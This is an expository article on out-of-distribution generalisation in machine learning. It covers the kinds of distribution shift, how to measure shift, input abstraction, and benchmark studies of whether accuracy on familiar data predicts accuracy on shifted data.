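# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the abstraction of a model's inputs

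## Training distribution, distribution shift and input abstraction

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a learned model's ability to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that each pair an input with its correct answer (the label). The standard theory assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as these examples, but often they do not. Accuracy usually drops when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner, a speech recogniser is used on a new accent, or the climate warms.

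How much a model's performance drops under distribution shift depends partly on the form of its inputs. A photograph can be given to the model as millions of pixel values or as an outline, and a weather record as raw humidity and temperature or as a ratio computed from them. The outline and the ratio are more abstract because they leave out detail. A common expectation is that detail helps on data close to the training data and hurts on data far from it. Testing this requires exact definitions of "close", "far" and "detail".

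### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

Picture a camera above a conveyor belt, and a model that sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Call a photograph $x$ and its label $y$. One August's photographs and labels follow some joint probability distribution $p(x,y)$, the training distribution. Another farm, season or buyer has its own distribution, $q(x,y)$. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write the model's average error on each as

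$$\epsilon_S(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(y,h(x))],\qquad \epsilon_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[\ell(y,h(x))],$$

where $h$ is the model and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty for answering $h(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then $1-\epsilon_S$ is the in-distribution (ID) accuracy, that is, accuracy on new examples from the training distribution, and $1-\epsilon_T$ is the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The word "new" matters. A model can memorise its training examples and still do badly on fresh ones from the same farm, which is why Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, keeps generalisation to new samples apart from generalisation to new distributions.

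### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The usual kinds of shift each change one factor and keep the other fixed, as a table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) shows.

Suppose the farm plants more of a larger variety. The photographs change, but a given photograph still implies the same ripeness. This is covariate shift, in which $p(x)$ becomes $q(x)$ and $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Now suppose a hot week raises the share of ripe fruit from 50% to 80%, but ripe tomatoes look the same as before. This is label shift (also called prior probability shift), in which $p(y)$ becomes $q(y)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. Finally, suppose a new buyer with longer lorry routes wants firmer fruit and rejects some tomatoes as overripe that the last buyer would have accepted. The photographs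 are the same but the correct answers differ, so $p(y\mid x)$ becomes $q(y\mid x)$, which is called concept shift.

Covariate and label shift are easy to confuse, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle. Label shift also changes the inputs, as when more of the photographs show red fruit after the hot week. The difference is that label shift can change the probability that a tomato with a given appearance is ripe, while covariate shift does not. For example, if one in five ripe tomatoes and one in five unripe ones look orange, an orange tomato is ripe half the time when half the crop is ripe, and 80% of the time when 80% of the crop is. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label.

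Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer, is the worst kind of distribution shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. In the extreme case, reversing every label in a binary classification task would reduce the accuracy of a model from 95% to 5% on the same inputs.

Terminology varies between sources. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer, whereas *COOkeD* (2025), on image classifiers, uses it for classes that were absent from training. Sources also classify the same kind of change differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats a move from photographs of cats and dogs to cartoons of them as covariate shift, while Rohlfs treats the move from photographs to cartoons as a change in the target function.

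Chen and Xia's analysis suggests why the second disagreement is hard to settle. Training data determine $p(y\mid x)$ only where $p(x)$ is positive. If the training distribution contains photographs but no cartoons, it does not determine what label a cartoon should get, so whether the relation "changed" for cartoons has no definite answer. They address this by pairing training inputs with test inputs so that the total distance between partners is small (an optimal transport problem, with an entropy term that makes the pairing unique), then averaging the difference in label distributions over the pairs. The result is well defined even without overlap, but it depends on how one measures the distance between two inputs.

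### Measuring near and far

"Near" and "far" shifts are small and large departures from the training distribution, and the words mean little until someone names the measure.

The simplest way to measure a distribution shift is in a physical unit, such as the brightness of the lamp above the belt or, in climate research, degrees of warming. Such a unit is easy to read and the same for every model, but it does not show how unusual the new inputs are. Halving the lamp's brightness is a much larger shift for a farm whose lamps never flickered than for one whose lamps always did. Elapsed time has the further problem that the world does not change at a steady rate, so next August's tomatoes may resemble this August's more closely than January's do.

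One way to take the training data into account is to measure distance in standard deviations of that data. *Less is more* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme heat at kilometre scale, describes each data set as a cloud of points in two climate variables. It measures the distance between the centres of the training and test clouds, with each axis divided by the training cloud's standard deviation. A model with varied training data is therefore closer to any given target than one with narrow data. The paper also used cross-validation to test alternatives, including distance to the nearest training example and distance beyond the edge of the training data.

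A third approach compares whole distributions. For two probability densities $p$ and $q$ of some feature, the Hellinger distance is

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}.$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 when the densities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart, it equals $\sqrt{1-e^{-d^2/8}}$, which gives 0.34 at one standard deviation, 0.63 at two, 0.93 at four and above 0.999 at eight. It is therefore good at ranking modest shifts but nearly useless for ranking extreme ones. The transport distance that Chen and Xia use keeps growing with the gap, but it depends on the units. Replacing brightness by its logarithm changes a transport distance but not the Hellinger distance.

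All these statistical measures also depend on the feature they are applied to. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) simulated an ocean-covered planet at two surface temperatures 8 degrees apart and compared the air at a pressure level about four kilometres up. For the same warming, the distance between the two climates depended on how humidity was expressed. It was 35.1% of the maximum Hellinger distance for specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per mass of air, but 8.2% for relative humidity, which divides the vapour present by the amount at saturation. For the saturation deficit, the difference between those two amounts, it was 36.5%. Beucler and colleagues caution that matching the distributions of single variables is necessary but not sufficient for matching the whole input, because the variables can still combine in new ways.

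### Interpolation, new combinations and extrapolation

The distance between training and test data doesn't capture the direction of the shift, which can matter just as much. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built image sets from controllable factors such as shape, size and colour, and withheld certain values or combinations of values from training. Training on small and large hearts and testing on medium ones is interpolation, since the new value lies between known ones. Training on small hearts and large squares and testing on large hearts and small squares is composition, since each value is familiar but the combination is new. Training on small and medium objects and testing on large ones is extrapolation.

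In all of these splits, the training and test images are disjoint, so the Hellinger distance between them is 1 whether the test images show medium hearts or gigantic ones.

Models differ most when they extrapolate. A linear regression extends its straight line beyond the data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, finds the closest training inputs and returns their outputs, however far away the new input is. Beucler and colleagues write that there is generally no reason to expect neural networks to give good answers well outside the training set, and that different training methods on the same data gave drastically different answers. Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models and found that when a factor left the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it. The models still estimated the other factors fairly accurately, as long as only one had left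 its range.

### Generalisation and detection

The terms "near" and "far" have a different meaning in the neighbouring field of OOD detection. Generalisation research evaluates a model's answers on shifted inputs, whereas detection research evaluates whether a system raises an alarm when an input is so unfamiliar that it should withhold its answer. If a tennis ball rolls down a fruit-sorting belt, "ripe" and "unripe" are both wrong, so an alarm is the only useful output.

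The standard OOD-detection benchmarks for image classifiers count an input as OOD only if it belongs to a class outside the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that a blurry dog is therefore still in-distribution for a classifier of animals that includes dogs. In generalisation research, the same blurry dog is a typical OOD test case. Larger shifts also make generalisation harder but detection easier. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's "near" group contains photographs of other objects, and its "far" group contains digits, textures and scenery. The near group is harder for a detector because its images look more like the training images. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, similarity of meaning was too ambiguous to use, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how well detectors had done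 on them. A "far" result from this literature is thus no evidence about a classifier's accuracy under a large shift.

Researchers disagree about where OOD generalisation should end and OOD detection begin. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that treating covariate-shifted inputs as OOD contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) in effect replies that some shifts destroy the information needed for a prediction. A tomato is still recognisable through a slightly blurred lens but not through one covered in mud, and a sensible system would refuse to answer in the second case. That seems right, but someone still has to decide which shifts justify a refusal.

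Detecting out-of-distribution inputs also depends on details that a model may discard. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to flag dogs by the distance of their internal features from the training features. The score was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. An abstract input can cause the same failure because it deliberately leaves out detail. If the input is a fruit's ratio of red to green, a green apple and an unripe tomato may have the same value.

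### Abstraction maps

That ratio is an example of an abstraction map, a function $\varphi$ from raw inputs $x$ to descriptions $z=\varphi(x)$ that gives some different inputs the same description. One description is coarser, or more abstract, than another if it can be computed from the other but not vice versa. Ordered from finest to coarsest, the descriptions in this example are the photograph, its average red and green values, their ratio, and a three-way category of red, orange and green. The coarsest map gives every photograph the same description. Many pairs of descriptions have no order, such as a tomato's colour and its outline, because neither can be computed from the other.

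Changing the description of the input can change the kind of shift as well as its size. If the lamp fades to half brightness and the camera responds in proportion, every pixel value halves but the red-to-green ratio stays the same, so a model that receives only the ratio gets the same input as before.

An abstraction can also turn covariate shift into a change in the relation between input and answer. Suppose the farm grows a few pear-shaped tomatoes that are yellow when ripe, next to round ones that turn yellow before they ripen. Out of 100 tomatoes, 20 are yellow and unripe and 10 are yellow and ripe. The next year the farm grows more of the pear-shaped variety, and the counts become 10 and 30. On full photographs this is covariate shift, since shape still reveals the variety. On colour alone, the probability that a yellow tomato is unripe has fallen from two thirds to one quarter, so the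 relation between input and answer has changed. This happens because the map from photographs to colour merges the two varieties, whose proportions changed.

Three other practices resemble input abstraction. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights or switching off random units during training. It leaves all the detail in the input, where the model can still rely on it. Beucler and colleagues combined regularisation with transformed inputs, which shows that the two are separate choices. Coarser output labels merge answers. Replacing five grades of ripeness with two, for example, makes the question easier, so the accuracies are not comparable. Compression for storage is designed so that the original can be rebuilt. A lossless format keeps all different photographs distinct, so it is not an abstraction. A lossy format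 like JPEG does merge some, but engineers chose what it drops to suit the human eye rather than the sorting task.

### What a coarser input cannot add

A map cannot create information about the answer. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. If $z=\varphi(x)$, then

$$I(Y;\varphi(X))\le I(Y;X),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, is the average amount by which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The consequence for error is

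$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_p\,[\ell(Y,g(\varphi(X)))]\ \ge\ \min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_p\,[\ell(Y,h(X))],$$

with the minimum over all possible decision rules. The proof takes one line: any rule $g$ that works on descriptions also works on raw inputs, if one computes the description first. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to find the best rule, a coarser input can therefore at best equal a finer one on the training distribution. It does equal it when the discarded detail is irrelevant, that is, when $p(y\mid x)$ depends on $x$ only through $\varphi(x)$. In the first tomato year it falls short. The best rule on colour alone calls every yellow tomato unripe and gets 10 in 100 wrong, all of which the shape would have settled. (With limited data a coarse input can win even here, because a model needs fewer examples to learn from it.)

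The same principle applies to the distance between distributions. Applying the same map to training and test inputs can reduce the Hellinger distance between their distributions but never increase it. The distance was slightly larger for saturation deficit than for specific humidity, which is consistent with this rule because saturation deficit also depends on temperature and so is not a function of specific humidity alone. A small distance is not enough for good predictions, since mapping every photograph to one symbol reduces the distance to zero but leaves the model with no information about the photograph.

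The inequality for error also holds on the shifted distribution $q$ if the model is trained on $q$. Under a shift, the model is trained on $p$ and scored on $q$, and neither input is guaranteed to do better. The ratio does better under the faded lamp, while the full photograph does better on the pear-shaped tomatoes. On either distribution, a coarse input never carries more information about the answer than the fine input it came from, so any advantage it has on $q$ must come from the rule that training on $p$ selects.

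## Whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data

Researchers have compared thousands of models that receive the same input, mostly on three families of benchmarks, to see whether those with higher accuracy on new data from the training distribution (ID accuracy) also have higher accuracy on shifted data. The results help in deciding whether to remove detail from the input. If higher ID accuracy usually comes with higher accuracy on shifted data, then fitting familiar data well doesn't conflict with coping with unfamiliar data, and discarding detail that raises ID accuracy looks unwise. If it often comes with lower accuracy on shifted data, discarding that detail looks more promising.

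### What the benchmarks shift

ImageNet contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Its variants keep all or some of the classes and replace the test images. For ImageNet-V2, researchers collected new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-A contains real photographs that its makers chose because they were likely to fool classifiers. Researchers usually train a model on the original photographs and compute its accuracy on each variant.

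How much accuracy drops depends heavily on the variant of the test set. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It gets 81.5% on the ordinary test photographs, 74.2% on lightly pixelated ones, 47.8% on heavily pixelated ones, 33.0% on sketches and 13.6% on ImageNet-A.

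WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose shifts come from real applications. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, and the test photographs come from cameras not used in training. In Camelyon17, the model decides whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital not in the training data, with its own staining and imaging. In FMoW, the model classifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, so good results in Europe can't make up for bad ones in Africa.

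DomainBed combines seven image datasets, each divided into several domains. In one dataset, PACS, the domains differ in style, from photographs to sketches. Researchers train a model on all domains but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each domain. The benchmark was built to compare 14 training algorithms, most of them designed for robustness. The DomainBed study found that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary procedure of minimising average loss over the training examples, outperformed the specialised methods, according to *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported in earlier papers to inconsistent evaluation.

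Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ODP-Bench* that no algorithm has yet shown a significant improvement over empirical risk minimisation. They also tested ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted test sets. The methods did well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. A benchmark of artificial corruptions may therefore make accuracy on shifted data seem more predictable than it is.

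### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence against a trade-off comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, including deep networks, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points fell close to a single rising line.

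The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so equal steps near the top are harder to gain than equal steps in the middle. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, to both axes. It stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. The fitted trend is then

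$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+b.$$

For example, with a slope $a$ of 1 and an offset $b$ of −0.5, a model with 95% ID accuracy should reach about 87% on the shifted data, and one with 99% should reach about 97%.

The table shows how well some of the lines fit. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

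| Training data | Shift | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Repeat of the data collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | Repeat of the data collection (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
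| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the dataset) only moved it along the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. This finding is stronger than a correlation, because it means that most of the usual ways of improving a model raise its accuracy on shifted data only by the amount the line predicts.

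Older theory gave no reason to expect this. It bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, which allows OOD accuracy to lie anywhere within a band. Miller and colleagues instead offer a simple case in which a line must appear. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centre $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Now shift the data by replacing $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Working out both accuracies gives

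$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

When the dimension $d$ is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$. The last term then shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, and every classifier lies close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This result depends on $\Delta$ being independent of $\theta$. If the shift opposes a feature that many classifiers use, the last term can be large and negative, especially for the classifiers that use the feature most.

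The linear relationship also failed on some real data. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the spread. When Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that it enlarged the cloud of data without changing its shape, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. That agrees with their theory, but they had no general way to predict which shifts would produce a line.

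### Effective robustness

A rising line makes OOD accuracy a poor measure of robustness by itself, since any improvement on familiar data raises it. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues had introduced earlier, is the OOD accuracy that remains after subtracting the line's prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))+b\right).$$

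Few models lay far above the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues cite earlier tests on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (everyday objects from unusual viewpoints) and FMoW (satellite images), in which adversarial training, data augmentation and other robustness methods gave no improvement over baselines trained by empirical risk minimisation. The main exceptions had learned from additional data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training (zero-shot) lay above the line for CIFAR-10.2. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, lay slightly above it. Fine-tuning pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 raised their accuracy on both tests but put them back on the line. Fine-tuned networks also stayed on the line on FMoW, but they followed a different line on iWildCam (wildlife camera photos). Miller and colleagues conjecture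 that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which all look straight down.

A model can gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. For example, if a ten-class model with 95% ID and 87% OOD accuracy answers at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 52.5% and about 49%. The example line above predicts only 33% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the half-random model has an effective robustness of about 16 percentage points. Miller and colleagues mention this in a footnote. A coarse input that makes the task harder could raise effective robustness in the same way, so a fair comparison also has to report OOD accuracy itself.

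### Inverse correlations on real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) dispute the obvious reading of these results, which is that trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy are rare outside contrived examples. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they argue that earlier studies missed trade-offs because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

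They started with Camelyon17. The dataset's creators had published ten networks of one design, DenseNet-121, trained from different random seeds. Teney and colleagues froze each network except for its last layer, which they retrained with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data (epochs). This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. Because these all landed in a small region of the plot, they also trained last layers in groups of 24 with an added penalty for similarity:

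$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\ \sum_{i<j}\nabla g_i\cdot\nabla g_j .$$

Here $\nabla g_i$ is the gradient of classifier $i$'s highest output with respect to the features, and it shows which features that output is most sensitive to. A small dot product means that two classifiers rely on different features, so the penalty produces classifiers that solve the same task in different ways.

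In nearly all of the ten networks, more epochs of ordinary training slightly raised accuracy on the old hospitals (ID) and lowered it on the new hospital (OOD). The pattern was much clearer among the diverse classifiers, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising.

To explain why others had missed the trade-off, Teney and colleagues replotted their own ERM results, keeping only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and combining all ten networks in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a large earlier study. This is the most convincing part of the paper, because the trade-off is visible or hidden in the same data depending on which models one plots.

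Many researchers tune each method for the highest in-distribution (ID) accuracy and then report its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. This discards any model that gave up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy, and so removes the evidence of a trade-off. Teney and colleagues criticise *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark with deliberately misleading backgrounds, for this. *Spawrious* tuned all methods to between 98% and 99% ID accuracy and then found no correlation with OOD accuracy, which is unsurprising when ID accuracy hardly varies.

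Four of five further datasets showed inverse correlations. One was Waterbirds, whose makers paired each type of bird with a type of background and reversed the pairing for the test, which makes an inverse correlation almost inevitable. WildTime-arXiv is better evidence because nobody designed its shift to mislead a model. The task is to assign each research paper's abstract to one of 172 categories, and the test abstracts come from a different period. Runs with higher ID accuracy again tended to have lower OOD accuracy, both across training methods and within them.

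Teney and colleagues order the possible relationships between ID and OOD accuracy by the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, such as that from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. Under a larger one, such as when models are trained on sketches and tested on photographs, ID accuracy no longer determines OOD accuracy. Under a still larger shift, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, and under the most severe shifts no model does well. If this is right, it supports the claim that what improves accuracy under a small shift can reduce it under a large one. But they call the ordering informal and give no separate measure of the size of each shift. For example, they seem to place Camelyon17 beyond the sketch-to-photograph shift because of the pattern that the ordering is supposed to explain.

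The evidence is also limited because the ID differences among the ERM classifiers were small and the paper doesn't estimate how common inverse correlations are. Methods that add knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off on Camelyon17 is specific to a particular network and way of training.

### What a positive line leaves untested

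Accuracy on shifted data could also rise with accuracy on familiar data because of the choice of test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them and camels by the sand. A test set with new farms and deserts would be a distribution shift, but the model could still use the background to tell cows from camels.

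In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) apply this objection to the standard benchmarks. They argue that the rising lines are an artefact of test sets in which the unstable cues don't change in a way that harms the model. If so, a high score on such a benchmark isn't evidence that a model avoids unstable cues.

A cue can become less reliable on shifted data without changing which model does better. Suppose an animal's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time on any data, and the background does so 95% of the time in training. A model that uses only the background then beats one that uses only the shape by ten points there. If the background is right 90% of the time on the test data, the background model still wins, so higher accuracy on familiar data still goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. The order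 reverses only when the background's reliability drops below 85%. On benchmarks with milder changes, models that rely on the unstable cue score higher.

Independent descriptions of the benchmarks partly support this. *Spawrious* notes that DomainBed, apart from its coloured digits, was not designed around misleading cues. It adds that FMoW's later test images don't reverse the training set's associations between region and label. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) likewise distinguishes datasets such as Waterbirds, where one simple cue shifts strongly, from DomainBed, where the shifts are subtler and more complex.

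The line may also hold on average but fail for part of the test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect, a gradient-based method that searches a shifted test set for subsets on which the line fails. Overall accuracy can hide such a subset. For example, a stronger model might get 85% on four fifths of the images, where a weaker one gets 70%, but only 30% on the remaining fifth, where the weaker one gets 50%. Overall, the stronger model would still be ahead, with 74% to the weaker one's 66%. A search through enough subsets will find some on which the line fails by chance, so it matters that the subsets OODSelect found were semantically coherent, meaning that their images had something recognisable in common.

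We shouldn't disqualify a benchmark just because accuracy on it rises with accuracy on familiar data. If we did, no result could ever count as evidence that a natural shift was harmless. Someone who will use a satellite model on next year's images has good reason to care about FMoW, whether or not it isolates a misleading cue. But the two papers do undermine the inference from "familiar and shifted accuracy rise together on these test sets" to "unstable cues seldom matter".

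### Noisy labels

Errors in the training labels can also make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the type of object correlated with the region. When they also corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated. With clean labels, the correlation was positive, so the unstable cue alone was not enough to reverse it in this experiment. The correlation was also positive, but weaker, when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised them.

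They explain this with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the answer. The features that matter point to the right label, so a model can fit a mislabelled example only by using some irrelevant detail of it. The small weights it puts on such details do little harm on familiar data, but their effects can add up when a shift changes many of the details at once.

The formal version covers a linear classifier and a shift that leaves the relevant features alone. Let $n$ be the number of nuisance features with non-zero weight, and let those weights have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against them, let $\sigma$ bound the randomness of the shift in each feature, and let $C$ be the highest score the classifier gives to any input. If the scores are small enough for the combined push to overturn them, the probability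 of misclassifying an input that the classifier had labelled as positive is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma=\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

With $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\sigma=1$ and $C=2$, for example, the guaranteed error is 22% for 50 nuisance features and 99% for 100. The error rises because the pushes all go the same way and add up, while the randomness partly cancels out.

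More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the linear simulations of Sanyal and colleagues, increasing the training set always raised ID accuracy, but it lowered OOD accuracy when the labels were noisy. This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 result of Miller and colleagues, in which more data raised both accuracies along the same line. The most likely reason is that the simulations combined noisy labels, full memorisation and a shift against the nuisance features.

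The makeup of the training data can also produce a trade-off in large pretrained models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, varying the share of training examples with misleading cues from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, both models improved on kinds of misleading cue that were absent from the training data, but got worse on examples without misleading cues.

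### From one shifted test set to another

A model with high effective robustness on one test set may lack it on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this for language models using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides how the second relates logically to the first, for instance whether it follows. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets (SNLI or MNLI) and tested them on seven other datasets throughout training.

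Two shifted scores will usually rise together just because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on test set $d$ from the ID score, using checkpoints saved during training. The residual at checkpoint $t$ is

$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}),$$

which is how much better or worse the model did than its ID score would suggest. They then computed the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets. This partial correlation answers the question that matters here: when a checkpoint does unexpectedly well on one shift, does it also do unexpectedly well on another?

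The partial correlations followed no general pattern. A pair of test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Which model did better on shifted data also depended on the test set. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on familiar data and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0%. On SciTail, a set of science questions recast as inference problems, OPT led by 76.8% to 60.7%. But OLMo2 led by 69.6% to 49.7% on PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words and has a chance level of 50%.

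The study covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the models may have been exposed to some of the test sets before fine-tuning. The residuals also track fluctuations within training runs, so they are less informative about differences between separately designed models. Still, results on one shifted test set are clearly weak evidence of general robustness.

### Small differences among similar models

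Ho and colleagues studied differences between designs in a much larger sample. Their benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, contains 3,000 vision transformers that differ in width, depth and other dimensions, each tested on eight ImageNet variants. Training so many networks separately would have taken too much compute, so they took 1,000 from each of three "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller ones. Each smaller network inherited its weights from its supernet.

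Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. By this measure, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was generally low, except on ImageNet-P, the mildest of the eight shifts, which slightly perturbs the photographs. The networks with the best ID accuracy for their size were usually not the best under shift. On ImageNet-C, the gap between the best and worst networks widened as the corruption became more severe.

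This result need not contradict accuracy on the line, because the two studies compared very different ranges of models. Within each of the three families of transformers, ID accuracy varied by only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points, while accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic images, varied by 8 to 10. Miller and colleagues compared everything from simple classifiers to strong deep networks. A line can fit that whole range well and still be useless for choosing between two models half a point apart. The 3,000 networks also share weights, so they are not independent, which is another reason for caution. Still, among similar networks, a small lead in ID accuracy is weak evidence of a lead under any but the mildest shift.

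### From changing the model to changing the input

Nearly all of these studies vary the model or its training and leave the form of the input alone, so they can't show whether a model with a coarser input would fall on the same line. They do show how far above the line it would need to be to match a model with a more detailed input. On the example line, a coarse input that lowers ID accuracy from 95% to 90% lowers the predicted OOD accuracy from 87% to 78%, so the model would need nine points of effective robustness. That is a large gain for mild shifts, where models fall close to the line and few methods have risen above it.

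In theory, abstracting the inputs can change how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on shifted data. In the Gaussian case, the linear trend holds for classifiers chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data can supply this knowledge. A person can also supply it, for example by replacing pixel values with a colour ratio because the lamp above the belt will fade. In the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, a map that deletes the nuisance features reduces $n$ to zero, so the errors can't accumulate. Both arguments assume that the designer deletes the right details.

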